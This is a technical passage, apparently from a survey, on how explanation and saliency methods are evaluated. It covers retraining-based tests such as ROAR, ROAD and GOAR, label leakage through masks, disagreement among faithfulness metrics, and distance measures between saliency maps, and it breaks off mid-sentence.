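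One study compared eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10, deleting either the most or the least important pixels first. A good method should do well with both orders, so the two rankings of the methods should be similar. The table gives rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
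| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the average colour as filler, smoothed Integrated Gradients was the best of four related methods in one removal order and the worst in the other. With the new filler, it was the best in both orders.

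Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings any more. Scoring one method then took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes. More importantly for an auditor, the score again applies to the model being explained.

However, agreement between the two orders does not show that the shared ranking is correct. ROAD also has the weakness that Picard and colleagues found in inpainting, which is that filling a hole from its surroundings can restore the removed evidence. ROAD works only where neighbouring features resemble each other, so it suits photographs but not medical records.

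### Explanations that encode the answer

Some explanation methods learn to encode the class in the mask. L2X and INVASE each train two networks together: a selector, which picks a few features of each input, and a predictor, which classifies the input from those features alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the selector can classify the input itself and convey the class through its choice of features. When they allowed L2X just one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector can signal each digit by choosing a pixel in a different position.

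The same trick can hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In one example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. The selector can pick the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever picking the blood test, although the test matters for everyone. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases.

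ROAR cannot detect this kind of code, because a new model trained on the selected features can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains a single evaluator on inputs where every feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the input. Which features are hidden during training is therefore unrelated to the class, so the evaluator has no code to learn. To score an explanation, they give the evaluator the selected features and measure its accuracy. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

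| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X scores about what guessing would give. REAL-X was introduced in the same paper as EVAL-X, and its predictor is trained on randomly masked inputs exactly as EVAL-X is, so some of its lead comes from this shared training method. EVAL-X can also be given inputs unlike those it was trained on. Random masking leaves about half of a digit's 784 pixels visible, so an image with only one visible pixel practically never occurs in its training.

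Well-known methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM can leak the answer in a different way. They explain the score of one chosen class, and researchers who test them sometimes choose the true class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that the top-ranked features then favour the right answer, while the evidence against it is left out. They imagine a hospital note reading "denies chest pain", for a patient with a 55% chance of being readmitted. An explanation of the class "readmitted" that omits "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. If the patient was readmitted, the explanation seems to predict the outcome better than the whole note does.

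No explanation that ignores the true label can do this on average, so such a result is a sign of leakage. They tested for leakage in heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes, using an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. On all three, many of the seven methods that explain a chosen class gave the evaluator a higher score with some of the features than it got with all of them. Errors in the evaluator can also cause this, but two methods that on average cannot leak exceeded the full-input score only slightly, which suggests that leakage caused most of the excess.

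Those two methods, SHAP-KL and a faster version of it, value a set of features by how closely it reproduces the probabilities of all the classes. A simpler precaution is to explain the class that the model predicts. This prevents leakage of the true label on average, although the explanation can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is. With this precaution, methods that consider all the classes had only a small advantage. These methods came first on the heart recordings and retinal images, but LIME and a version of SHAP came first on the discharge notes.

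### Blurring a map improves its score

Another objection to ROAR starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that says processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring a saliency map without consulting the model or the image therefore cannot add information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that the blurred map can still get a better ROAR score than the original.

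They first prove this is possible with an example of two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random. The label is the value of the first pixel. One model relies on the first pixel and another relies on the second. A correct explanation ranks the pixel its model uses as most important, and ROAR then deletes that pixel.

| Explanation | Accuracy after retraining, first model | Accuracy after retraining, second model |
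|---|---|---|
| Correct for each model | 50% | 100% |
| Always ranks the first pixel first | 50% | 50% |

Lower ROAR scores are better, so an explanation that is the same for every model scores better than the correct one. The second model is a poor classifier because the pixel it uses is unrelated to the label. The correct explanation gets a worse score because it identifies that pixel.

Song and colleagues then tested real maps on three image datasets. They applied a Gaussian blur or a filter that spreads each bright spot over its neighbours. For each filter and benchmark, they made 81 comparisons between the filtered and untreated maps.

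| Benchmark | Better score after Gaussian blur | Better score after spreading |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts show only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, gave inconclusive results.

The likely cause is the shape of the removed regions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can recover most of the information lost when scattered pixels are removed, but removing a solid block can take out a bird's whole head. Song and colleagues compared removing randomly scattered pixels with removing a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area, using CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

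| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither the choice of the rectangle nor that of the scattered pixels depends on the model, yet the rectangle would easily beat the scattered pixels under ROAR. For the real methods, the roughness of each method's masks was measured by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among the methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

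This casts doubt on the results of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, the two best-scoring methods in the original study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels scattered over the picture. Some of the two methods' large lead may therefore come from deleting compact regions.

The theorem does not show that a blurred map is a worse explanation. Removing the speckle from a photograph adds no information about the scene, but it can bring each pixel's brightness closer to the true value. Blurring a noisy saliency map could likewise improve its ranking of the pixels. But the experiments do show that a better ROAR score is not enough to conclude that a map contains more information about the model, since a random rectangle can also improve the score.

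### Moving the input instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, blame a flaw in ROAR on the deletion itself, which removes a pixel completely or not at all. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first feature, by 2 in the second, and hardly at all in the third. A retrained model can separate them using either of the first two features, so accuracy falls only when both are removed. ROAR therefore gives the attributions (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) the same score, even though only the first matches the true difference.

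GOAR treats the attribution as a direction and subtracts a multiple of it from each input, so that features with high scores move furthest, and then retrains. The subtraction leaves a pattern that a new model could use to identify the class, much like the holes in ROAR. To remove this pattern, Park and colleagues add noise to the modified inputs and clean them with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy data into realistic data. When they skipped this step, every attribution method scored worse than random directions. They also count an example as misclassified if the new models got it wrong at any stage, because an input that moves far enough becomes easy to classify again.

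GOAR was tested on artificial data with 64 features and a known correct direction, with increasing amounts of noise mixed into the correct attribution. GOAR distinguished good attributions from noisy ones, but ROAR and ROAD did not. A second test used the OpenXAI benchmark, where the coefficients of a logistic regression serve as the correct explanation. The table shows how each score correlated with the overlap between an explanation's top features and the correct ones.

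| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

GOAR also had the highest correlation on almost all of the benchmark's other measures of agreement. The negative correlations mean that ROAR and EVAL-X tended to give higher scores to the wrong explanations.

However, GOAR's success is partly built into the benchmark. For a linear model, the gradient is the direction that changes the output most over a given distance, and the benchmark also treats the gradient as the correct explanation. As expected, plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored best on the real datasets. GOAR measures sensitivity, as does the small-perturbation score of Nieradzik and colleagues, so an explanation of how much each feature contributed could score worse just because it measures something else.

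GOAR also does not answer the objection from information theory, although Seo worked on both papers. In the test with 64 features, the correct direction is the difference between the two class averages, so anyone could compute it from the data and get an excellent score without looking at a model. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

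### Why Integrated Gradients lost to random pixels

Compact holes cannot explain why real methods did worse than random deletion, because random pixels are about as scattered as possible. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues offer another explanation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026). ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so it deletes those with large negative attributions last, and these can reveal the class.

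Suppose a classifier treats snow as evidence for wolves and against huskies, and 80 of 100 snowy pictures show wolves while the other 20 show huskies. ROAR deletes the snow from the wolf pictures, where its attribution is high and positive, but leaves it in the husky pictures, where its attribution is negative. Every picture that still has snow now shows a husky, so snow has gone from weak evidence about huskies to a perfect sign of one. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens in general when two classes share a feature that is stronger evidence for one of them.

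Even features of the object itself can have negative attributions. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature that raises the raw score for "husky" a little and the score for "wolf" a lot will lower the probability of "husky". A correct attribution of that probability therefore gives the feature a negative value.

One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their attributions and ignore the signs. In one example with 90% of the features deleted, this brought accuracy 6% below the level for random deletion, so the explanation method now did better than chance. Squaring the attributions also removes the signs. When Hooker and colleagues did this in the original study for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, all three went from worse than random to slightly better.

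Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse ROAR by keeping the top-ranked features and deleting the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. To score well on ROAR, a method must in effect find everything in the image that is relevant to the class, including things the model never learned to use, whereas the reversed test only requires the features it picks to be useful. To save time and stay closer to the explained model, Cai and colleagues retrain only its final layer, on 10% of the data and for 10% of the usual number of passes, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

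They combine this with a matching test that deletes the features with the largest attributions of either sign. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area is better, and a useless explanation would score about zero.

| Dataset and network | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
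| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would perform best. They treat its success as evidence that their test works, which is partly circular. They also deleted features by setting them to the same filler values that Integrated Gradients starts from, which gives that method an advantage over methods with no filler.

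The failure of Integrated Gradients on the Swin transformer suggests that the test does not simply favour that method. Cai and colleagues suggest that it failed because effects cancelled out along the method's straight path. For the function (x1 − x2)² at the input (1, 1), starting from (0, 0), the two features are equal all along the path, so the gradient is always zero. Both features get an attribution of 0, although removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1. Averaging over noisy paths avoids this, and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients scored about 30 on both ImageNet networks.

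Because the reversed test rewards high accuracy, a mask that reveals the class improves a method's score, whereas in ROAR it lowers the score. A fully retrained model could learn L2X's one-pixel code, giving L2X an almost perfect score. Retraining only the final layer makes such a code harder to learn but does not rule it out. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and found that this barely separated the methods.

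### The case for retraining

In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey say that retraining takes a lot of computation but consider it easier to defend than most tests of faithfulness, since it deals directly with distribution shift, while deletion and insertion do not. They are right about this, and the random control of Hooker and colleagues is still the clearest demonstration of how much the shift can matter. This is a reason to prefer retraining to plain deletion, but controlling for the shift does not address the leaks through the mask or the reward for compact holes.

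Song and colleagues would also keep ROAR, but they recommend reporting the roughness of each method's masks next to its score, so that readers can see how much of one method's advantage might come from the shape of the removed regions.

Their results also suggest a stricter control than random pixels. Researchers could shuffle a method's masks among the images, which would keep the shapes of the removed regions but break their connection to each image's content. A method that clearly beat its own shuffled masks would have found something specific to each image. But the retrained models might be the only ones that use this information, so an auditor would still need a test on the original model.

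## How far the metrics agree with one another

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed a new or modified metric for automatically scoring explanation methods. It sorted the metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which are mainly meant to measure faithfulness. Thirteen groups use only the explanation and the input, and another 13 also use the model's outputs or internal activity. Seven alter the input, six alter the model, and two need special data or models with a known answer. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so researchers mostly use them to rank methods. The review did not test whether different metrics give the same ranking.

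The metrics can disagree even on the small model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3. Deletion ranks attribution C = (5, 4, 3) above B = (0, 1, 2), while infidelity, computed by removing one feature at a time, ranks B above C.

### Rankings that change from image to image

Researchers usually measure agreement with a rank correlation. They have two metrics rank the same explanation methods and compare the rankings. Kendall's τ does this by counting pairs of methods:

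τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Spearman's correlation uses the same scale but is calculated from the ranks themselves.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a further test from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters give similar marks. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and computed Krippendorff's α:

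α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than they would be by chance. Values below about 0.65 usually count as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one small network and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images: plain gradients, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. The table shows α for three metrics and two fillers.

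| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the highest-ranked pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between attributions and the effects of removal | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding an edge detector to the methods raised the highest value to 0.48, which is still low. With 10,000 images, each method's average score was very precise but of little use for predicting which method would score best on the next image. This is a serious limitation for an auditor examining one particular decision.

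Changing the order of removal also reversed the ranking. Gradient × input and SHAP did best when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of flat colour, and filling these with the average colour removes little that a network needs.

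For SHAP, the images whose output fell most when their top-ranked pixels were removed also tended to have the largest falls when their bottom-ranked pixels were removed (a correlation of 0.77). A single image's score therefore partly reflects how fragile the prediction is, regardless of how good the explanation is. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network only illustrate what can go wrong, but later studies with more networks found similar problems.

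### Which metrics overlap

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 metrics on nine explanation methods and three dummy methods that ignore the model, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It called two metrics potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, meaning they put at least 95% of the pairs in the same order.

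Two pairs of metrics reached this level on ImageNet. One pair measures how concentrated a map is, and the other measures the average and largest change in a map when the input changes slightly. Neither pair tests faithfulness. No two of the six faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation on every combination of network and dataset.

Even a single faithfulness metric could give different rankings depending on what replaced the removed pixels. Stassin and colleagues ran each metric with black, white and two kinds of random filler. For Pixel Flipping, which is essentially the deletion score, τ between the rankings from two fillers was sometimes below 0.2. Selectivity, which removes square patches instead of scattered pixels, was much steadier, with τ values above 0.85.

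Newer results are more mixed. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, reports strong correlations among several faithfulness metrics, but infidelity and one monotonicity score correlated with none of the others. Measured agreement also depends on whether results are pooled. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric whose rank correlation with infidelity was 0.12 when all results were pooled, but 0.43 within a single combination of dataset, model and data split. The 0.43 figure is more relevant to someone choosing a method for one model.

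### Third on one metric, sixteenth on another

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, LATEC. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. The data are images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three networks for each type, making 7,560 combinations.

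Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how far the model's output falls. The table gives its rank among the 17 methods on images, after averaging over networks and datasets.

| Faithfulness metric | What it does | Rank of Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correlates attributions with the effects of removing random groups of pixels | 2 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Does the same with groups of pixels in rank order | 3 |
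| Region Perturbation | Replaces the highest-ranked square patches | 3 |
| IROF | Removes segments of similar pixels | 5 |
| ROAD | Fills removed pixels so that they are hard to detect | 8 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether images with similar maps get the same prediction | 10 |
| Insertion | Restores the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image | 12 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Correlates attributions with uncertainty in the output | 14 |
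| Infidelity | Compares predicted with actual changes in the output | 14 |
| Deletion | Removes the highest-ranked pixels, 50 at a time | 15 |
| Pixel Flipping | Blacks out the highest-ranked pixels, 224 at a time | 16 |

Occlusion ranks among the best methods on the first three metrics and among the worst on the last two, so a paper could make it look good or bad by choosing which metrics to report. The standard deviation of its 11 ranks is 5.1, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, so the metrics agree on this method no better than chance.

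Klein and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Occlusion's scoring of whole regions. It cannot show which pixels within a region matter most, and metrics that remove pixels in small steps penalise this. Region Perturbation replaces whole patches, which is nearly what Occlusion does. But the shared use of patches cannot fully explain the gap, because LIME and Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a linear model, also scored the images in square blocks, and Region Perturbation ranked them 16th and 17th. The metrics also differed in how they filled the removed pixels. Region Perturbation used random values and Pixel Flipping used black.

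The metrics agreed more closely on some other methods. On images, seven of the 11 ranked LIME 16th or 17th, and none ranked it above ninth.

However, metrics can agree with one another and still be wrong. LATEC's three complexity metrics gave almost identical rankings, but they scored Grad-CAM's smooth blobs as more complex than the speckled maps of Integrated Gradients. This is because they are calculated from each pixel separately, regardless of whether the bright pixels are next to each other. Klein and colleagues think most people would find the speckled maps more complex.

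### Useless explanations as a check

Like Nieradzik and colleagues, Stassin and colleagues used dummy explanations to test whether metrics give useless explanations poor scores. Their three dummies were random noise, an edge detector and a bright blob in the middle of the picture. No faithfulness metric ranked all three poorly on every network and dataset. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity ranked random noise highly on ResNet-50, and one monotonicity score ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

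Unlike random noise, the blob is a slightly unfair test, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, where the blob may cover the evidence by chance.

Dummies can also put a raw score in context. In the small model, A's deletion score of 0.83 means little until one knows that a random order averages 1.5. The usual practice is to compare an explanation with a random one, but a single random explanation may happen to be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, compare each explanation with its own reverse instead:

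Quality Gap Estimate = score of the explanation − score of the same explanation in reverse order

Reversing an explanation means giving the highest attribution to the feature that had the lowest, and so on. The reverse of A = (2, 1, 0) is B = (0, 1, 2), whose deletion score is 2.17. A is better than its reverse by 1.33, and B is worse than its reverse by the same amount. With the filler from clinic 1, A and B both scored 2.5, so the gap is zero. An auditor who saw only the zero could not tell whether the explanation was mediocre or the filler was a bad choice.

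Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the estimate on two small datasets where they could score every possible ordering of the features, up to 3,628,800 for each input. On the dataset with ten features, the estimate ranked 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the raw score. They had to average more than six random explanations to do as well, which took several times as much computation. The advantage was smaller on individual pixels of ImageNet photographs, where τ was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than with a single random explanation.

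Someone comparing several methods on the same image has a simpler solution. Subtracting the same random explanation's score from every method's score doesn't change their order. The reverse is more useful when there is only one explanation.

The estimate also made Pixel Flipping more reliable. Reliability is scored from 0 to 1 and is higher when a metric changes little after small disturbances and a lot after large ones. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.63 with a random explanation to 0.85 with the estimate. But Eiras-Franco and colleagues designed the estimate to preserve the raw metric's ranking as far as possible, so if the metric ranks a wrong explanation above a right one, the estimate usually will too.

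### From one model to another

Published comparisons of explanation methods often use one or two networks. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, used a benchmark called Meta-Rank to test whether the best method on one network is also best on others. They ranked eight methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets, removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. Not every network was paired with every dataset, so there were 26 cases in all. They considered two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

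| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

LRP came last on ImageNet with an Inception-v4 network but did much better with a ResNet-18 or a VGG-19. ROAD did not fix this inconsistency. Duan and colleagues tried it on four cases and found no strong correlation between any two.

The threshold of 0.8 is demanding with only eight methods. If one method moves four places and the rest keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Many of the rankings that failed the test may therefore have been similar, but a four-place move would matter a great deal to someone choosing that method.

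Rankings changed much less during a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on aerial and satellite images, the rankings halfway through training were almost the same as those at the end. A developer who continues training a model may therefore not need to repeat the whole comparison, but one who switches to a different architecture probably should.

Klein and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding from LATEC that rankings usually carry over between networks and datasets of the same type, though they change substantially between types of data. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because LATEC averages over many metrics, which smooths out some of the changes that a single removal test would show. LATEC also found exceptions, notably LRP and the class activation methods. Grad-CAM ranked third for faithfulness on the convolutional image networks but between ninth and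 tenth on the transformer, and a variant called Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth to 14th. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many starting points, came first on both.

A ranking from a model-dependent metric applies to the models that the researchers tested and may not hold for others. Some methods, such as Expected Gradients on images, may be good first choices for a new network. But if two auditors choose Grad-CAM based on the same benchmark, one for a convolutional network and the other for a transformer, they could get explanations of very different quality by the benchmark's own standards.

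Duan and colleagues combine their 26 cases into one leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they take the share p of cases in which one beats the other, convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and find scores whose differences match these values. Gradient × input comes first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, a gap that corresponds to gradient × input winning slightly more than half the cases. The leaderboard is a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing about the model they will explain, but someone who already has the model can run the test on it directly.

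### Unreliable metrics or different questions

One explanation for the disagreement is that the metrics measure the same thing poorly. The results for random noise are the best evidence for this, because noise doesn't correctly explain anything about a model. The effect of the filler is further evidence, since few people who run Pixel Flipping care whether the filler is black or white.

The other possible reason the metrics disagree is that they measure different properties. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.5 to anyone with a family history of diabetes, and a risk of 1 to anyone with both high blood glucose and high body weight. For a patient with all three, the output is 1. Family history is the most important feature in one explanation of this output, and glucose is the most important in another.

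| Feature named | Output with only that feature | Output without that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Family history | 0.5 | 1 |
| Glucose | 0 | 0.5 |

Family history scores higher on sufficiency, usually defined as how well the chosen features support the prediction on their own. Glucose scores higher on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls without the chosen features. Neither result is an error, and more careful measurement would not make the two metrics agree.

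Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They consider "faithful" an incomplete requirement. A metric completes it by specifying which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

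In LATEC, ROAD's rankings correlated negatively with those from deletion and Pixel Flipping. This could be because distribution shift distorted the older metrics' scores and ROAD corrected them, but ROAD could also be the one that is wrong.

Why the metrics disagree matters most when their results are averaged. If ten metrics are noisy measurements of one property, their average should be more accurate than any one of them. If they measure different properties, the average may not be useful to anyone. Klein and colleagues partly allow for this by reporting the spread of each method's ranks alongside the average. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary metrics with different settings and comparing the results with those for random explanations.

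Both explanations are probably true of the current metrics. Testing a metric on random explanations can show that it does not work on a given model, but the choice among the remaining metrics depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues consider the notices in which American lenders must give people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. They find that the purpose of the notice and the rules about its content justify some of the choices in a metric but leave others open. Similarly, if the diabetes patient wants to know what to change, glucose is the better answer, because lowering it would halve the predicted risk. Family history is the better answer if they want to know which single feature would put them at risk on its own.

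## Comparing saliency maps as distributions over the image

A simpler approach is to compare the explanations with each other. If two methods each produce a saliency map for the same photograph, a computer can calculate how far apart the maps are without running the model again. This model-independent comparison doesn't rely on human participants, who can prefer a wrong explanation because it looks sensible. It needs no filler value, so the comparison itself causes no distribution shift that could confuse the model. It also avoids retraining, which produces a different model from the one that needs explaining, and one that could predict the class from the shape of the removed regions.

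Rhodes, Bian and Demir (2024) make this case in *Quantifying Explainability with Multi-Scale Gaussian Mixture Models* and propose their own distance. They object that removal scores require access to the model, depend on the sample and the image size, and take longer if the model is slow. Access can be an obstacle for an auditor, since a company might hand over saliency maps but not the network that produced them.

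The argument is incomplete, because many explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and RISE, themselves run the model on altered inputs. If the network responds erratically to those inputs, the maps will be misleading before anyone compares them.

### From a map to a distribution

A probability distribution over an image gives each pixel a share of the total. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. A common way to turn a saliency map into a distribution is to drop the signs and divide each attribution by the total:

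pᵢ = |aᵢ| ÷ (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the distribution unchanged, which is usually an advantage because different methods use different scales. Dropping the signs is more harmful. If one map shows the snow raising the score for "wolf" and another shows it lowering the score by the same amount, the maps contradict each other, as SHAP and LIME did over body mass index. Without the signs, they become the same distribution and the distance between them is zero.

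### Four measures on four pixels

Consider an image with four pixels in a row, and three maps that each highlight a single pixel:

P = (1, 0, 0, 0), Q = (0, 1, 0, 0), R = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Most people would say that P is more like Q than like R, because the bright pixel in Q is next to the one in P. Three of the four measures below do not place P closer to Q than to R.

Pixelwise distance compares pixels at the same position in two maps. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)². For P and Q this is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, and it is the same for P and R.

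Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch:

SSIM = [(2μPμQ + c₁) × (2σPQ + c₂)] ÷ [(μP² + μQ² + c₁) × (σP² + σQ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σPQ is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. If the four pixels form one patch and the constants are negligible, P scores −0.33 against both Q and R.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the information lost when one distribution stands in for another:

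KL(P, Q) = the sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The KL divergence is infinite if Q is zero anywhere P is not, so it is infinite for both pairs. Software usually avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the shares, but the result then depends largely on the constant. With a constant of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, both divergences are about 36.

The Wasserstein distance treats P as a pile of material and finds the cheapest way to rearrange it into Q:

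W(P, Q) = the smallest possible sum of fᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

In this formula, fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. No amount can be negative, the total moved out of each pixel must equal its share in P, and the total moved into each pixel must equal its share in Q. Turning P into Q moves one unit of material by one pixel, so the distance between P and Q is 1, while turning P into R moves it three pixels, so the distance between P and R is 3.

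| Measure | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise (Euclidean) distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Structural similarity | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| KL divergence | Infinite | Infinite |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 3 |

The Wasserstein distance is also easier to interpret than SSIM because it is measured in pixels, while SSIM has no unit. With either measure, users must choose a threshold for treating two maps as alike. For SSIM, *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets the threshold at 0.99, based on earlier work relating SSIM to how similar two images look to people.

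This advantage disappears for tabular data, because there is no natural distance between a clinic code and a blood glucose reading. A tester could set the distance between every pair of features to 1, but the Wasserstein distance would then be half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which compares features one at a time, as pixelwise distances do with pixels.

### Where people look

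Eye-movement researchers adapted KL divergence from information theory and the Wasserstein distance from image matching, and some work on explainable AI took both measures from them. In eye-movement research, a saliency map is a prediction of where people will look in a picture. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analysed eight ways of scoring such predictions. They recorded where 39 people looked in 300 photographs during two seconds of viewing, then blurred the points where people's eyes had rested into a smooth reference map.

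Only the Wasserstein distance depended on how far a prediction was from the right place. It was also the least affected by missing pixels. When Bylinskii and colleagues deleted 75% of the bright pixels from a perfect map, its Wasserstein score worsened by only 17% of the difference between a perfect map's score and a uniform map's, because density from nearby pixels had to move only a short distance to fill the holes. With just 25% deleted, the map's KL divergence was already worse than a uniform map's.

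They also scored some very simple predictions. The overlap in the table is the smaller of the two maps' shares at each pixel, summed over all pixels, so identical maps score 1.

| Prediction | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one other person looked | 3.48 | 6.19 | 0.38 |
| A blob in the centre | 3.72 | 1.24 | 0.45 |
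| Where people looked in a different photograph | 4.59 | 6.12 | 0.34 |
| The same value everywhere | 6.35 | 2.09 | 0.33 |

The blob in the centre is the same for every photograph, except that it is stretched to fit the photograph's shape. It was still almost as close to the reference as a real person's gaze was when measured by Wasserstein distance, and closer on the other two measures. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a map can score well without using the picture's content.

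Some researchers also use human gaze as a reference for explanations. *There is More to Attention* (2025) compares saliency maps for vision transformers with gaze data, using measures such as overlap and correlation. Like the pointing game, this comparison tests plausibility.

### Gaussian mixtures at several scales

The distance that Rhodes and colleagues propose is called the eXplainable Multi-Scale GMM Distance (XMGD). It summarises each map as a set of smooth blobs and measures the work needed to turn one set into the other. Each blob is a Gaussian, a bell curve in two dimensions, and a weighted set of them is a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). The calculation has five steps:

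1. Take a saliency map, or the average of many maps, and rescale it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Lay the pixels out on a square with sides of length 1. At each pixel, place s ÷ b copies of a point, rounded down, where s is the pixel's value and b is a chosen step size. If b is 0.25, a pixel with a value of 0.8 gets three copies and one with a value of 0.2 gets none.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the points.
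4. Calculate the distance between the mixtures for the two maps.
5. Repeat the calculation on maps filtered with a 3 × 3 grid and a 5 × 5 grid, and average the three distances.

The fourth step uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares the distance that each piece of material travels. For two Gaussians there is an exact formula:

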